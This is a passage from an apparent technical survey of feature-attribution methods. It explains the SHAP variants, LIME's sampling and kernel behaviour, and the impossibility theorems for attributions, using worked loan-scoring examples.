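Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by conditioning, but conditional expectations are hard to compute, so they suggested independent replacement as an approximation. Much of the later argument is about whether that approximation was a compromise or an improvement. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gave the two positions their usual names, calling independent replacement "true to the model" and conditioning "true to the data".

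The best argument for independent replacement comes from Janzing and colleagues. A model is a program whose inputs cause its output. Anyone with query access can change the income input without changing savings, however the two are related in the real world. The payoff under independent replacement is exactly the expected output after such an intervention. Conditioning mixes an input's effect with the information that input carries about the others, so it can credit an input that the program ignores.

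This happens with real data too. Chen, Janizek and colleagues used health survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditioning also credited body mass index, which they had left out of the model. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression on three of ten features, and conditioning credited the other seven as well. They see a particular danger for fairness, because if a lender has removed a sensitive feature from its model, an explanation that still credits the feature could convince people that the lender uses it.

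Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, make the best case for conditioning. A model is trained on realistic inputs, so its outputs for other inputs may be arbitrary. Independent replacement averages those outputs into the explanation. Conditioning uses only the model's outputs for realistic inputs, so two models that give the same outputs for those inputs get the same explanations.

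Both arguments apply to the file of applicants above. The table shows three lenders that agree on the score of every applicant on file and differ only on combinations of features that no applicant has. The attributions are for the applicant with income 1 and savings 1.

| Lender's rule | Score for income 1, savings 0 | Score for income 0, savings 1 | Independent replacement (income, savings) | Conditioning (income, savings) |
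|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Smaller of the two | 0 | 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Erratic for unusual applicants | −9 | 0 | −2, 2.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Janzing and colleagues could point to the lender that uses only income and the one that uses the smaller figure. These lenders would treat a newcomer with income and no savings differently, and only independent replacement tells their rules apart. Frye and colleagues could point to the erratic lender. Its applicant would be told that her income lowered her score by two points, when the only basis for this is the score of an imaginary person. Fonseca and Stoyanovich call "true to the data" the only coherent target for anyone without access to the model.

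The experiments on each side are weaker evidence than they look. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value, set them to their averages in that order, and measured how quickly the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much faster with the ranking from independent replacement. But in a linear model, the SHAP value from independent replacement is exactly the change from setting the feature to its average, so that ranking was almost certain to do better on this test.

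For the opposite case, the same researchers used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditioning found more of the 40, because the model had picked some genes and ignored others that carried nearly the same information. This helps if the aim is to discover which genes to study. However, a type of regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes also spread the credit, without conditioning.

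Frye and colleagues tested the methods on outlier detection. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features. In a normal point, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden value. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five features followed the opposite value. Their detector identified every outlier, and they counted an explanation as correct if those five features received the five largest attributions. Independent replacement was wrong for about a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, and conditioning was wrong far less often. Independent replacement did worse because combining two normal points with different hidden values creates a new outlier. However, the test was ideal for conditioning, since the researchers had written the data-generating process and could sample from the exact conditional distributions.

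Analysts have to estimate those distributions, and simply averaging the predictions for people who match exactly soon fails. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a person who is 5.879 feet tall, a height that nobody else in the data may share. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every one of an applicant's values is unique in the data, all her features get the same attribution, whatever the model does. Whichever feature comes first identifies her completely and gets the whole attribution, and averaging over the orders then makes the features equal. Analysts can instead accept near matches, assume a bell-shaped distribution, or train a second model to fill in the missing values. The attributions depend on which method they choose, and with real data there is usually no way to check how good the estimate is.

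The dispute over sensitive features is the hardest to settle. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then trained it further to hide its dependence on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the people in the data. Independent replacement gave sex no importance in the new network, while conditioning gave similar explanations for both networks. An auditor who relied on independent replacement would have missed that the network's behavior had barely changed. But conditioning would also give sex importance in a model that used only hours worked, if men and women in the data work different hours. Conditioning can show that predictions are associated with sex, but an auditor would need other evidence to tell whether the model has reconstructed sex from other features or uses a legitimate feature that differs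 between the groups.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues conclude that the right version depends on the purpose, which seems correct. An applicant who wants to know how a particular lender's model treated her is asking about the model, so independent replacement is the better default. Its results are less trustworthy the more closely the features are related. One remedy, which Aas and colleagues also propose, is to explain closely related features as a group. In the table above, income and savings as a single group would get 0.5 for all three lenders under both versions, but the applicant would no longer learn which of the two mattered.

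*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another solution, replacing unknown features according to which features cause which. If higher income leads to higher savings but not the other way around, setting income changes the values filled in for savings, but setting savings doesn't change those filled in for income. This requires a causal diagram of the features, and few lenders could draw one that everybody accepts.

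The disagreement continues, and it affects what "SHAP" means. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditioning as the standard formulation, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of the most widely used software for tree models default to independent replacement. A reader who finds "SHAP values" in a paper or an audit has to check which version produced them.

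### Kernel SHAP: a weighted regression

The number of coalitions doubles with every added feature, so for most models the software has to estimate SHAP values from a sample. Kernel SHAP does this by regression. It looks for the numbers φ₀, φ₁, …, φₙ whose sums come closest to the payoffs of the coalitions, by minimizing

$$\sum_{S\subseteq N} k(S)\Big[v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Big]^2,\qquad k(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

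The weight k(S) is the Shapley kernel. Lundberg and Lee proved that the solution is exactly the Shapley values when the regression uses this weight and includes all coalitions. LIME fits a similar regression with a different weight, so its results generally differ.

The kernel gives the most weight to coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. With ten features, a coalition of one has a weight of 0.1, which is 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weight is treated as infinite and the regression must match both payoffs exactly. Kernel SHAP therefore guarantees completeness even when it samples only some of the other coalitions.

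For the loan applicant with both background rows, the empty coalition has a payoff of 0 and the full one a payoff of 1, so φ₀ is 0 and the two attributions must add up to 1. The payoff is 0.5 for income alone and 0 for savings alone, and the two coalitions have equal weight. Matching these payoffs exactly would give attributions that add up to only 0.5. Splitting the remaining 0.5 equally minimizes the squared error and gives 0.75 for income and 0.25 for savings, as before.

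With many features, the software samples coalitions at random, with probabilities that follow the kernel, and fits the regression to them. The estimates approach the true values as the sample grows, but these are still the values for independent replacement, because standard Kernel SHAP fills in unknown features from background rows. Aas and colleagues developed a version that conditions on the known features and released it as an R package.

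### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling follows the definition more directly. The software takes a background row and a random order of the features. It replaces the background values with the applicant's values one at a time in that order, queries the model after each replacement, and credits the change in output to the feature just replaced. Then it repeats the process with other orders and rows and averages the results.

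Suppose the software starts from the person with nothing and replaces income first. The score stays at 0, then rises to 1 when the software replaces savings, so savings get all the credit. In the reverse order, income gets it all. A single order can thus be badly wrong about individual features, even though its credits always add up correctly. As with Integrated Gradients, completeness doesn't show that the individual credits are accurate.

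Pairing each order with its reverse greatly improves the estimate. If the features interact only in pairs, one order and its reverse give the exact answer for a given background row, because each feature in a pair comes second in one of the two orders. Chen, Covert and colleagues compared several estimators on tree models whose exact values they could compute. A version of Kernel SHAP that pairs each coalition with its complement converged fastest on data with 10 and 79 features. With 280 features, methods that concentrated their queries on the features with the most variable contributions did better.

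### TreeSHAP: reading the model file

Models made of decision trees don't require sampling coalitions. A tree's prediction depends on a limited number of branches, and TreeSHAP uses them to account for all coalitions at once. It needs the model file, which the lender has but outsiders rarely do.

Two algorithms have this name. The interventional one uses background rows. For each background row and each leaf of the tree, it works out which features must come from the applicant and which from the row for a perturbed input to reach that leaf. Suppose a tree gives 1 point to people with an income of at least 1 and savings of at least 2, the background row is (0, 0), and the applicant has income 1 and savings 3. A perturbed input reaches the leaf worth 1 point only if both values come from the applicant, so each feature gets half a point. Adding up these shares over all leaves and averaging over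 the rows gives the exact SHAP values for that background. They are still an estimate for the whole population if the background is only a sample of it.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced the path-dependent algorithm, which needs no background data. At a split on a known feature, the algorithm follows the applicant's branch. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the number of training rows that took it. The model file usually records these counts. To avoid repeating this for every coalition, the algorithm goes through the tree once and tracks the proportion of coalitions that reach each leaf.

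Its designers meant this to approximate conditioning. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) shows that the approximation matches neither conditioning nor independent replacement, however much data there is. The paper also constructs two trees that make identical predictions but get different feature rankings. To see why this happens, suppose a lender approves people who have both high income and high savings. Of 100 training applicants, 40 have both, 10 have only high income, 10 have only high savings and 40 have neither. If approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the average is 0.4 and an approved applicant is 0.6 above it.

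In a tree that splits on income first, the expected score is 0.8 when only her income is known, because 40 of the 50 people with high income also have high savings. When only her savings are known, the algorithm sends half the weight down each income branch, and the expected score is 0.5. Income therefore gets 0.45 and savings get 0.15. A tree that splits on savings first makes the same decision about everyone, but savings get 0.45 and income gets 0.15. Conditioning and independent replacement both give each feature 0.3 for either tree. Frye and colleagues noticed the same bias toward early splits in their tests.

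By default, the SHAP software uses the interventional algorithm if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent one otherwise, so leaving out that argument changes the method. The path-dependent version is hard to defend for explaining a decision to the person affected, because its results can depend on how the software happened to arrange the tree.

| Method | What it needs | Exact or estimated |
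|---|---|---|
| All coalitions | Queries and background rows | Exact for those rows, but practical only with few features |
| Kernel SHAP | Queries and background rows | Estimate, unless it includes every coalition |
| Permutation sampling | Queries and background rows | Estimate, unless it covers every order |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | Model file and background rows | Exact for those rows |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | Model file with training counts | Gives the same result every time, but for a quantity of its own |
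| Linear SHAP | Model weights and feature averages | Exact for independent replacement |
| Deep SHAP, which passes credit back through a neural network | Model weights and background rows | Approximation, even with unlimited computing time |

### What a SHAP value means

A feature's SHAP value is the change in the model's expected output when that feature becomes known, averaged over all orders in which the features could become known. The value depends on the background data and on how unknown features are filled in.

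A SHAP value is commonly mistaken for the amount the prediction would change without the feature. With the background (0, 0), the loan applicant's savings have a SHAP value of 0.5, but if she lost all her savings, her score would fall by the full point. The same is true of her income. When features duplicate each other, the value can instead overstate the effect of removing one. *MinShap* (2026) gives an example, for importance across a whole dataset, of a feature that adds no information once the others are known but still has a positive Shapley value. A lender therefore couldn't rely on Shapley values to find unnecessary features to drop.

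People also misread the units of SHAP values. Many classifiers add up their evidence as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, and convert the total into a probability only at the end. For classifiers built with XGBoost, a popular library for tree models, the SHAP software explains the log-odds by default. A SHAP value of 1 then changes the probability by an amount that depends on the starting probability, not by one percentage point. It would raise one applicant's chance of default from 50% to 73%, but another's from 95% to only 98%. The software can explain probabilities instead, but for tree models this requires the interventional algorithm, so the user has to supply background data.

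## LIME: fitting a simple model around one prediction

LIME, which came out a year before SHAP, fits nearly the same regression as Kernel SHAP but lets the user choose the weights. The coefficients of the fitted surrogate model are the explanation.

### The procedure and the objective

LIME works as follows:

1. Divide the input into parts, such as words or income brackets, and represent it as a row of ones, with a one for each part.
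2. Make perturbed inputs by switching some of the ones to zeros at random and changing the input to match.
3. Query the model on each perturbed input.
4. Give each perturbed input a weight that depends on how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the answers from the ones and zeros.
6. Report the largest coefficients.

Write zᵢ for the row of ones and zeros of the i-th perturbed input, xᵢ for the perturbed input itself, and g for the surrogate, where g(z) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + βₙzₙ. LIME chooses the coefficients that minimize

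$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi(z_i)\big(f(x_i)-g(z_i)\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

D(z) is the distance between z and the original input. The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, so a small σ gives much weight only to near-copies of the input. Some descriptions write 2σ² instead of σ², which only rescales σ.

The term Ω(g) penalizes complicated surrogates. Ribeiro and colleagues limited the number of nonzero coefficients. They picked the features with the lasso, a type of regression that sets small coefficients to zero, and then fitted the chosen features by least squares. By default, the official Python package, lime, uses ridge regression, which pulls all the coefficients toward zero without removing any.

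### Tables, text and images

For tables, the Python software divides each numerical feature into four brackets, each holding a quarter of the training data. The explanation uses statements such as "income between 0.8 and 1.5", and a one means that the perturbed input falls in the same bracket as the applicant. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) explains that the software picks one of the four brackets at random for each feature, then draws a value inside that bracket from a truncated bell curve. The software treats every feature separately, so, like SHAP with independent replacement, it can query the model about a 22-year-old with 30 years of employment. It generates 5,000 perturbed inputs by default, and the R Project's manual for the R version lists the same default.

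For tables, LIME measures distance by counting the features that fall outside their original bracket. Published descriptions of the default width differ slightly. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, give it as three quarters of the square root of the number of features, and argue that this is too wide to be truly local. The resulting weights support their argument. However many features there are, a perturbed input with every feature outside the applicant's bracket still gets 41% of the weight of one with every feature inside. With the slightly larger width that Garreau and von Luxburg give, it gets 51%.

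For text, each distinct word is a part, and the software switches a word off by deleting it. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", which have nothing to do with religion. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class.

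For images, the parts are superpixels, which are patches of neighboring pixels with similar colors. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the default settings. The software makes 1,000 perturbed images, keeping each patch with probability one half and filling each of the others with its own average color. The user usually sees the five patches with the largest positive coefficients.

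The choice of parts limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". No selection of patches can explain that label, because the tint is in all of them. The 2025 survey *Which LIME should I trust?* cites versions of LIME for graphs, time series and survival models.

### The loan applicant again

The applicant has income 1 and savings 3, and her score is the smaller of the two. The simplest way to apply LIME is to switch a feature off by setting it to 0. This gives only four possible inputs, so no random sampling is needed. Suppose the user gives them these weights:

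| Features kept | Score | Weight | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and savings | 1 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Income | 0 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Savings | 0 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.1 | −0.67 |

Without a penalty, the best fit has an intercept of −0.67 and a coefficient of 0.8 for each feature. The surrogate's score for the applicant's real data is about 0.93, compared with the model's score of 1. The coefficients add up to 1.6, so LIME doesn't satisfy completeness here.

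If all four inputs have equal weight, the coefficients fall to 0.5 each and the surrogate predicts 0.75 for the applicant. These coefficients are also the SHAP values for the background (0, 0). Equal weights always reproduce the Shapley values with two features, but generally not with more. If the user instead narrows the kernel so that the weights are 1, q and q², both coefficients approach 1 as q approaches 0.

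The weights matter this much because savings add one point if the applicant keeps her income and nothing if she doesn't. A linear surrogate has only one coefficient for savings to represent both effects, and the weights determine how much each one counts. If the model only added income and savings together, each feature would have the same effect whether or not the other was present, so the weights wouldn't matter.

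The kernel width has no correct value, because neither the model nor the data determines how different someone can be from the applicant and still be a useful comparison. A narrow kernel gives the effect of removing one feature while keeping the rest, and a wide one mixes in the effect of removing it along with others. Both effects are reasonable to measure, but an applicant who receives only the coefficients can't tell which one the lender chose.

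The explanation also depends on how the software perturbs the input. Suppose it adds random noise to the applicant's real income and savings instead of switching them off, then fits a line to the results. Very small noise gives slopes of 1 for income and 0 for savings, which is the gradient. Bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 2 gives slopes of 0.76 and 0.24, because savings are the smaller figure in about a quarter of the perturbed inputs. In a narrow neighborhood, savings can therefore be as important as income if "close" means one feature removed, or completely unimportant if it means all features slightly changed.

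### What LIME converges to

With real data the software has to sample, so the coefficients contain some random error, which shrinks as the number of samples grows. Garreau and von Luxburg worked out what remains for the default version for tables, apart from feature selection and the ridge penalty. When the kernel is very wide, the limit is simple. A feature's coefficient is the model's average output when that feature stays in its original bracket, minus the average output when it doesn't:

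$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j=1]-\mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j=0]$$

The expectations are over the perturbed inputs. The same formula holds for images, with patches instead of brackets. For the applicant, the average score is 0.5 with her income kept and 0 without it, which gives the coefficient of 0.5 found with equal weights.

The analysis implies that a feature the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. It also implies that the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations, and that if the model is linear, each coefficient is proportional to the model's own weight for that feature. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) found that LIME's explanations of text models are also meaningful when the model is linear or a simple decision tree.

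LIME is also indirectly related to the gradient. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, proved that for a linear model, a simplified version of LIME gives each feature a coefficient proportional to its gradient, but the proportion differs between features. For a model that computes 10 times the first feature minus 10 times the second, LIME gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1 at one input, although both gradients have the same size. The researchers concluded that users shouldn't put much weight on the size of the coefficients. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, therefore proposed sampling from a continuous distribution concentrated around the input. As the distribution narrows, the coefficients approach the gradient, which gives them a clear meaning. This can't work for text, and for random forests, which combine many decision trees, every coefficient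 eventually becomes zero.

Garreau and Mardaoui found that for sufficiently smooth image models, a patch's LIME coefficient is close to the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels. In a linear model, the two should match exactly if LIME replaces patches with black and Integrated Gradients uses a black baseline, because both multiply each pixel's value by its weight in the model. The methods give different results when features work only in combination. Garreau and Mardaoui tested a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a certain shape is lit. When four patches contained parts of the shape, LIME gave each about one eighth, so the coefficients added up to half of the output. SHAP with a black background would give each patch a quarter.

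### When coefficients vanish or mislead

LIME's settings can make an important feature disappear from an explanation. *Explaining the Explainer* reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, which set the second feature's coefficient to about zero, although the model relies on both features equally. The paper used a simplified version of LIME that measures distance between the actual values. In the default version, which counts brackets instead, the number of brackets can make a linear model's feature disappear, but the kernel width cannot.

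Suppose a model's score rises in proportion to income, and incomes are spread evenly from −10 to 10 around the average. With five brackets, an applicant with average income falls in the middle one. The average income across the other four brackets equals the average in hers, so income gets a coefficient of zero, however strongly the model depends on it. With four brackets, the average falls on the boundary between two. Income then gets a coefficient of 3.3 times the model's weight on income if she earns slightly more than average and −3.3 times that weight if she earns slightly less, even though the model scores the two cases almost identically. Applicants who fall in the same brackets on all features get the same explanation, even if their scores differ.

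For nonlinear models, changing the kernel width can also reverse a coefficient's sign, as Garreau and von Luxburg observed in a model of wine quality. A lender could then list the same fact as counting for or against an applicant, depending on a setting the applicant never sees.

A very narrow kernel can reduce every coefficient to zero. Gaudel and colleagues found this when they explained a random forest's classification of a wine using a kernel width of 0.1. Nearly all the weight was on perturbed inputs almost identical to the wine, so a constant fitted them well. The penalty also pushes the coefficients toward zero. Garreau and von Luxburg state that all coefficients approach zero as the width shrinks, but their formula for linear models doesn't contain the width. For those models, the penalty must cause the shrinkage, because it outweighs the data once the weights are tiny.

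Tan, Tian and Li (2023) describe the same effect for images in *GLIME*. They calculate that with 20 patches and the default width of 0.25, an image that keeps half of its patches gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. But they measure distance by the number of missing patches. With the cosine distance that Garreau and Mardaoui describe as the default, the same image gets a weight of 0.50. The problem therefore affects anyone who pairs a small width with the wrong distance, but the default settings for images should avoid it.

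Coefficients can mislead even when the sampling works perfectly. Suppose a lender gives a bonus point only to people in both the second income bracket and the top savings bracket. An applicant in the second income bracket with low savings doesn't get the bonus, and changing her income alone wouldn't get it for her. With four brackets and equal weights, LIME gives her income a coefficient of +0.25 and her savings −0.08. Her savings kept her from getting the bonus, but they look less important than her income, which made no difference to her score. Garreau and von Luxburg found this pattern with decision trees and consider it an undesirable artifact, although they expect it to be less visible when there are many features.

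In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) criticize both LIME and SHAP using the example of a model that chooses between formulas based on a single feature, much as a lender might have separate formulas for renters and homeowners. Both methods can give a renter credit or blame for facts that appear only in the homeowners' formula, because some of the perturbed inputs turn her into a homeowner. This happens even if the features are independent and the calculation is exact. It is a fault if the applicant wants to know which facts her own score depended on. It is easier to defend in SHAP, which is meant to explain why her score differs from the average for a population that includes homeowners, than in LIME, which is meant to describe how the model behaves for inputs close to hers.

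In images, LIME can miss the importance of a patch that is already a single color, such as a piece of clear sky. Filling the patch with its average color changes almost nothing, so its coefficient will be near zero even if the model depends on it.

### Checking the local fit

LIME has one practical advantage, which is that the user can check how well the surrogate imitates the model. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing this information along with the explanation. The usual measure is the weighted R²:

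$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i \pi(z_i)\big(f(x_i)-g(z_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \pi(z_i)\big(f(x_i)-\bar f\,\big)^2}$$

Here f̄ is the weighted average of the model's outputs. An R² of 1 means the surrogate reproduces the model on the perturbed inputs, and 0 means it does no better than a constant. Computing R² on the inputs used to fit the surrogate needs no extra queries, but new perturbed inputs make the check more reliable because a flexible surrogate can overfit the old ones.

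In the loan example, R² is 0.87 with the first set of weights and 0.67 with equal weights. A low R² is a good reason to reject an explanation, because the coefficients then describe a surrogate that behaves unlike the model, but a high R² is weaker evidence for accepting one. As the kernel narrows, R² approaches 1 whether the software switches features off or adds tiny amounts of noise. Savings get a coefficient of 1 when features are switched off and 0 when noise is added, so users can't choose the right neighborhood by comparing R².

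In practice the fit is often poor. Gaudel and colleagues found that, for two wines, the surrogate explained no more than 60% of the variation in the random forest's output, whatever the kernel width. Tan and colleagues show a photograph for which the surrogate's R² is close to zero. They trace this to the perturbed images, which are typically about 70% as far from the original as a completely black image is. Weighting the samples by proximity can't make the explanation local if none of them are close to the original.

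Recent attempts to improve the fit change the surrogate, the sampling or both. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) replaces the linear surrogate with a decision tree whose sharp splits are smoothed into curves. In explanations of a neural network on eight tabular datasets, the average R² was 0.51 for the linear surrogate, 0.60 for an ordinary tree and 0.75 for the smoothed tree. The smoothed tree improved most on the linear surrogate for California house prices, raising R² from 0.30 to 0.96, although the ordinary tree reached 0.89. For house prices in Ames, Iowa, the linear surrogate did best, with 0.87 against 0.71 for the smoothed tree.

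These gains may not improve the explanation. A linear surrogate's coefficients are the whole model, so R² measures how well the explanation itself describes the neighborhood. A tree must first be summarized as a list of numbers. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos discuss using its gradient at the input, but the gradient may describe the neighborhood badly even if the tree describes it well. In the loan example, a surrogate that copied the model perfectly would have a gradient of 0 for savings.

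Shrestha and colleagues developed HF-LIME, which changes LIME's sampling to draw perturbed inputs from a ball around the original and replaces its linear surrogate with one made of connected line segments. They tested it on five datasets and three types of model, and measured the typical size of the surrogate's error instead of R². On average, the error was 65% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than that of LEMON, an earlier method that samples from a ball but keeps a linear surrogate.

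Their credit dataset has 15 features. At LIME's default width, the average errors in the predicted probability were:

| Model explained | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.320 | 0.145 | 0.090 |
| Neural network | 0.650 | 0.321 | 0.308 |

An error of 0.650 is very large, since always answering 50% could never be off by more than 0.5. The test probably contributed to it by using points from the kind of ball that LEMON and HF-LIME train on, whereas LIME trains on a different distribution. Comparing LEMON with HF-LIME is fairer because both sample in the same way. In that comparison, the more flexible surrogate helped considerably with the random forest but hardly at all with the neural network. Even the best surrogate was typically off by about 30 percentage points on the neural network, which is far too inaccurate for explaining a credit decision.

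### The three methods side by side

The table shows all three methods' results for the loan applicant. Each row is correct for its own settings, so a lender that reports how much savings contributed also has to state the comparison used to calculate that number.

| Method and settings | Income | Savings | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | How did each feature raise the score as both grew steadily from nothing? |
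| Integrated Gradients, baseline (2, 0) | −0.5 | 1.5 | How did each feature change the score on a straight path from someone with income 2 and no savings? |
| SHAP, background (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | What does each feature add to the score of someone with nothing, averaged over both orders? |
| SHAP, background (0, 3) | 1 | 0 | What does each add for someone with the same savings but no income? |
| SHAP, both background rows | 0.75 | 0.25 | What does each add on average across those two people? |
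| LIME, on/off, weights 1, 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Which linear rule best predicts the score when features drop to 0, if inputs that keep more features count more? |
| LIME, on/off, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | Which linear rule best predicts it if all four inputs count equally? |
| LIME, very small continuous changes | 1 | 0 | How fast does the score change when each feature changes slightly? |

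## Proofs about what attributions cannot tell a user

An applicant who receives a list of attributions will probably use it to predict what would happen if her circumstances changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for flexible models such as neural networks, predictions made this way can fail to beat random guessing. The theorem covers Integrated Gradients and SHAP with independent replacement.

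### What the sign and the zero seem to mean

The toy loan model shows how such predictions go wrong. The applicant has income 1 and savings 3, and her score is the smaller of the two.

| Attribution | Tempting conclusion | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (2, 0): income −0.5 | A raise would lower her score | If her income rises to 2, her score rises to 2 |
| SHAP, background (0, 0): savings 0.5 | More savings would raise her score | Her score stays at 1 however much she adds |
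| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0): savings 0 | Her savings don't matter | If her savings fall to 0.5, her score falls to 0.5 |
| Either method, reference (1, 0): income 0, savings 1 | Only her savings matter | Small changes in income change her score, and small changes in savings don't |

The last row is the worst case, because both methods give the exact opposite of the model's behavior near the applicant. The attributions are all calculated correctly, but each one divides up the difference between her score and a reference score, while users are tempted to draw conclusions about how her score would change if her features changed.

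The theorem applies to every possible rule for interpreting attributions, including rules more careful than these simple readings, such as those that consider all the attributions together.

### The user's question as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a choice between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near one input. For the applicant, these might be:

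- H₀: a small raise would lower her score.
- H₁: a small raise would increase her score.

She doesn't know which model the lender uses, but she sees its attributions. Write Φ(f) for the attributions that a model f produces, and h(Φ(f)) for the probability that she answers H₁ after seeing them. Two numbers measure how well her rule h works in the worst case:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\min_{f\in H_1} h(\Phi(f)),\qquad \text{specificity}=\min_{f\in H_0}\big[1-h(\Phi(f))\big]$$

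Sensitivity is her chance of being right about the hardest model to recognize among those where a raise would help. Specificity is the same chance among models where a raise would hurt. If she ignores the attributions and flips a coin, both are one half. If she always answers H₁, sensitivity is 1 and specificity is 0. Guessing H₁ with any fixed probability gives a total of 1, so attributions are useful in this worst-case sense only if they allow a total above 1.

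The theorem states that for a complete and linear attribution method, no rule can do this:

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

An attribution method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's prediction and the reference prediction. It is linear if the attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of each model's attributions. The proof needs linearity only for models that add together a separate function of each feature, where each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

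The result also requires two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must include some that behave one way near the applicant and quite differently further away, a condition neural networks easily meet. Second, the question must concern only a neighborhood of the applicant, and at least part of the reference must lie outside it. If the baseline were inside the neighborhood, the attribution would be direct evidence of how the model behaves there.

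The theorem is about what a user can infer from methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP do. Later papers sometimes misstate it. Caraker and colleagues, whose own proof concerns correlated features and retraining, describe it as showing that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist", although both methods have these properties.

### Two lenders with the same attributions

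The proof constructs two models that have identical attributions but behave in opposite ways near the input. Suppose two lenders each score an applicant by adding points for income to the applicant's savings. The table shows the points each lender gives at several incomes, and the points change linearly between them.

| Income | Lender A's points | Lender B's points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
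| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The applicant scores 4 with both lenders. A small raise would increase her score with lender A and lower it with lender B.

When a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, completeness and linearity fully determine the attributions. Each feature gets its function's value at the applicant's input minus that function's value at the reference. With a reference of no income and no savings, Integrated Gradients and SHAP therefore both attribute 1 to income and 3 to savings for both lenders.

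The applicant sees the same numbers in both cases, so whatever rule she uses, she answers H₁ with the same probability in both. If that probability is 70%, she is right 70% of the time about lender A and 30% of the time about lender B. The two rates always add up to 100%.

A larger background doesn't solve the problem. Suppose SHAP uses two background rows, with incomes of 0 and 2. Lender A awards them 0 and 2 points, which average 1. Lender B's curve can turn upward again after 1.1 and reach 2 points at an income of 2, so its average is also 1. SHAP then gives income an attribution of 0 for both lenders, even though they still behave in opposite ways near the applicant. With more rows, Lender B's curve can generally still bend somewhere away from the applicant to make the averages match.

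Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a different decision. They also apply it to detecting whether a model relies on a spurious feature, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. Both tasks depend on how the output would respond to particular changes, so the same construction applies to both.

### How far the theorem reaches

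The theorem is about the worst case. It shows that attributions come with no guarantee, but not that they mislead users about most models or applicants. Lender B's rule has an odd peak just below the applicant's income, which a real lender would probably remove if it noticed.

A user can also draw sound conclusions from an attribution if she knows more about the model. In a linear model, a feature's attribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and the reference value. A user who knows both values can work out the weight, as long as they differ, and then calculate the effect of any change to that feature. She needs both values because the sign of the attribution alone can mislead. If the model gives income a positive weight and the reference is the average income, an applicant who earns less than average gets a negative attribution for income, even though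 a raise would improve the applicant's score.

A lender could instead use a flexible model but require that the score never fall as income rises. This rules out lender B, and the applicant knows without any attribution that a raise can't lower her score. Even with attributions, she can't tell whether a small raise would help, because two such models can have the same attributions while one is flat near her income and the other is steep.

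The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because it isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can be used to answer questions about sufficiently small changes, but it is hard to know how small a change must be. The gradient with respect to income is 1 for lender A and −1 for lender B. Lender B's gradient correctly implies that a slight pay cut would raise the applicant's score, but a cut from 1 to 0.5 would reduce her points for income to about 0.6.

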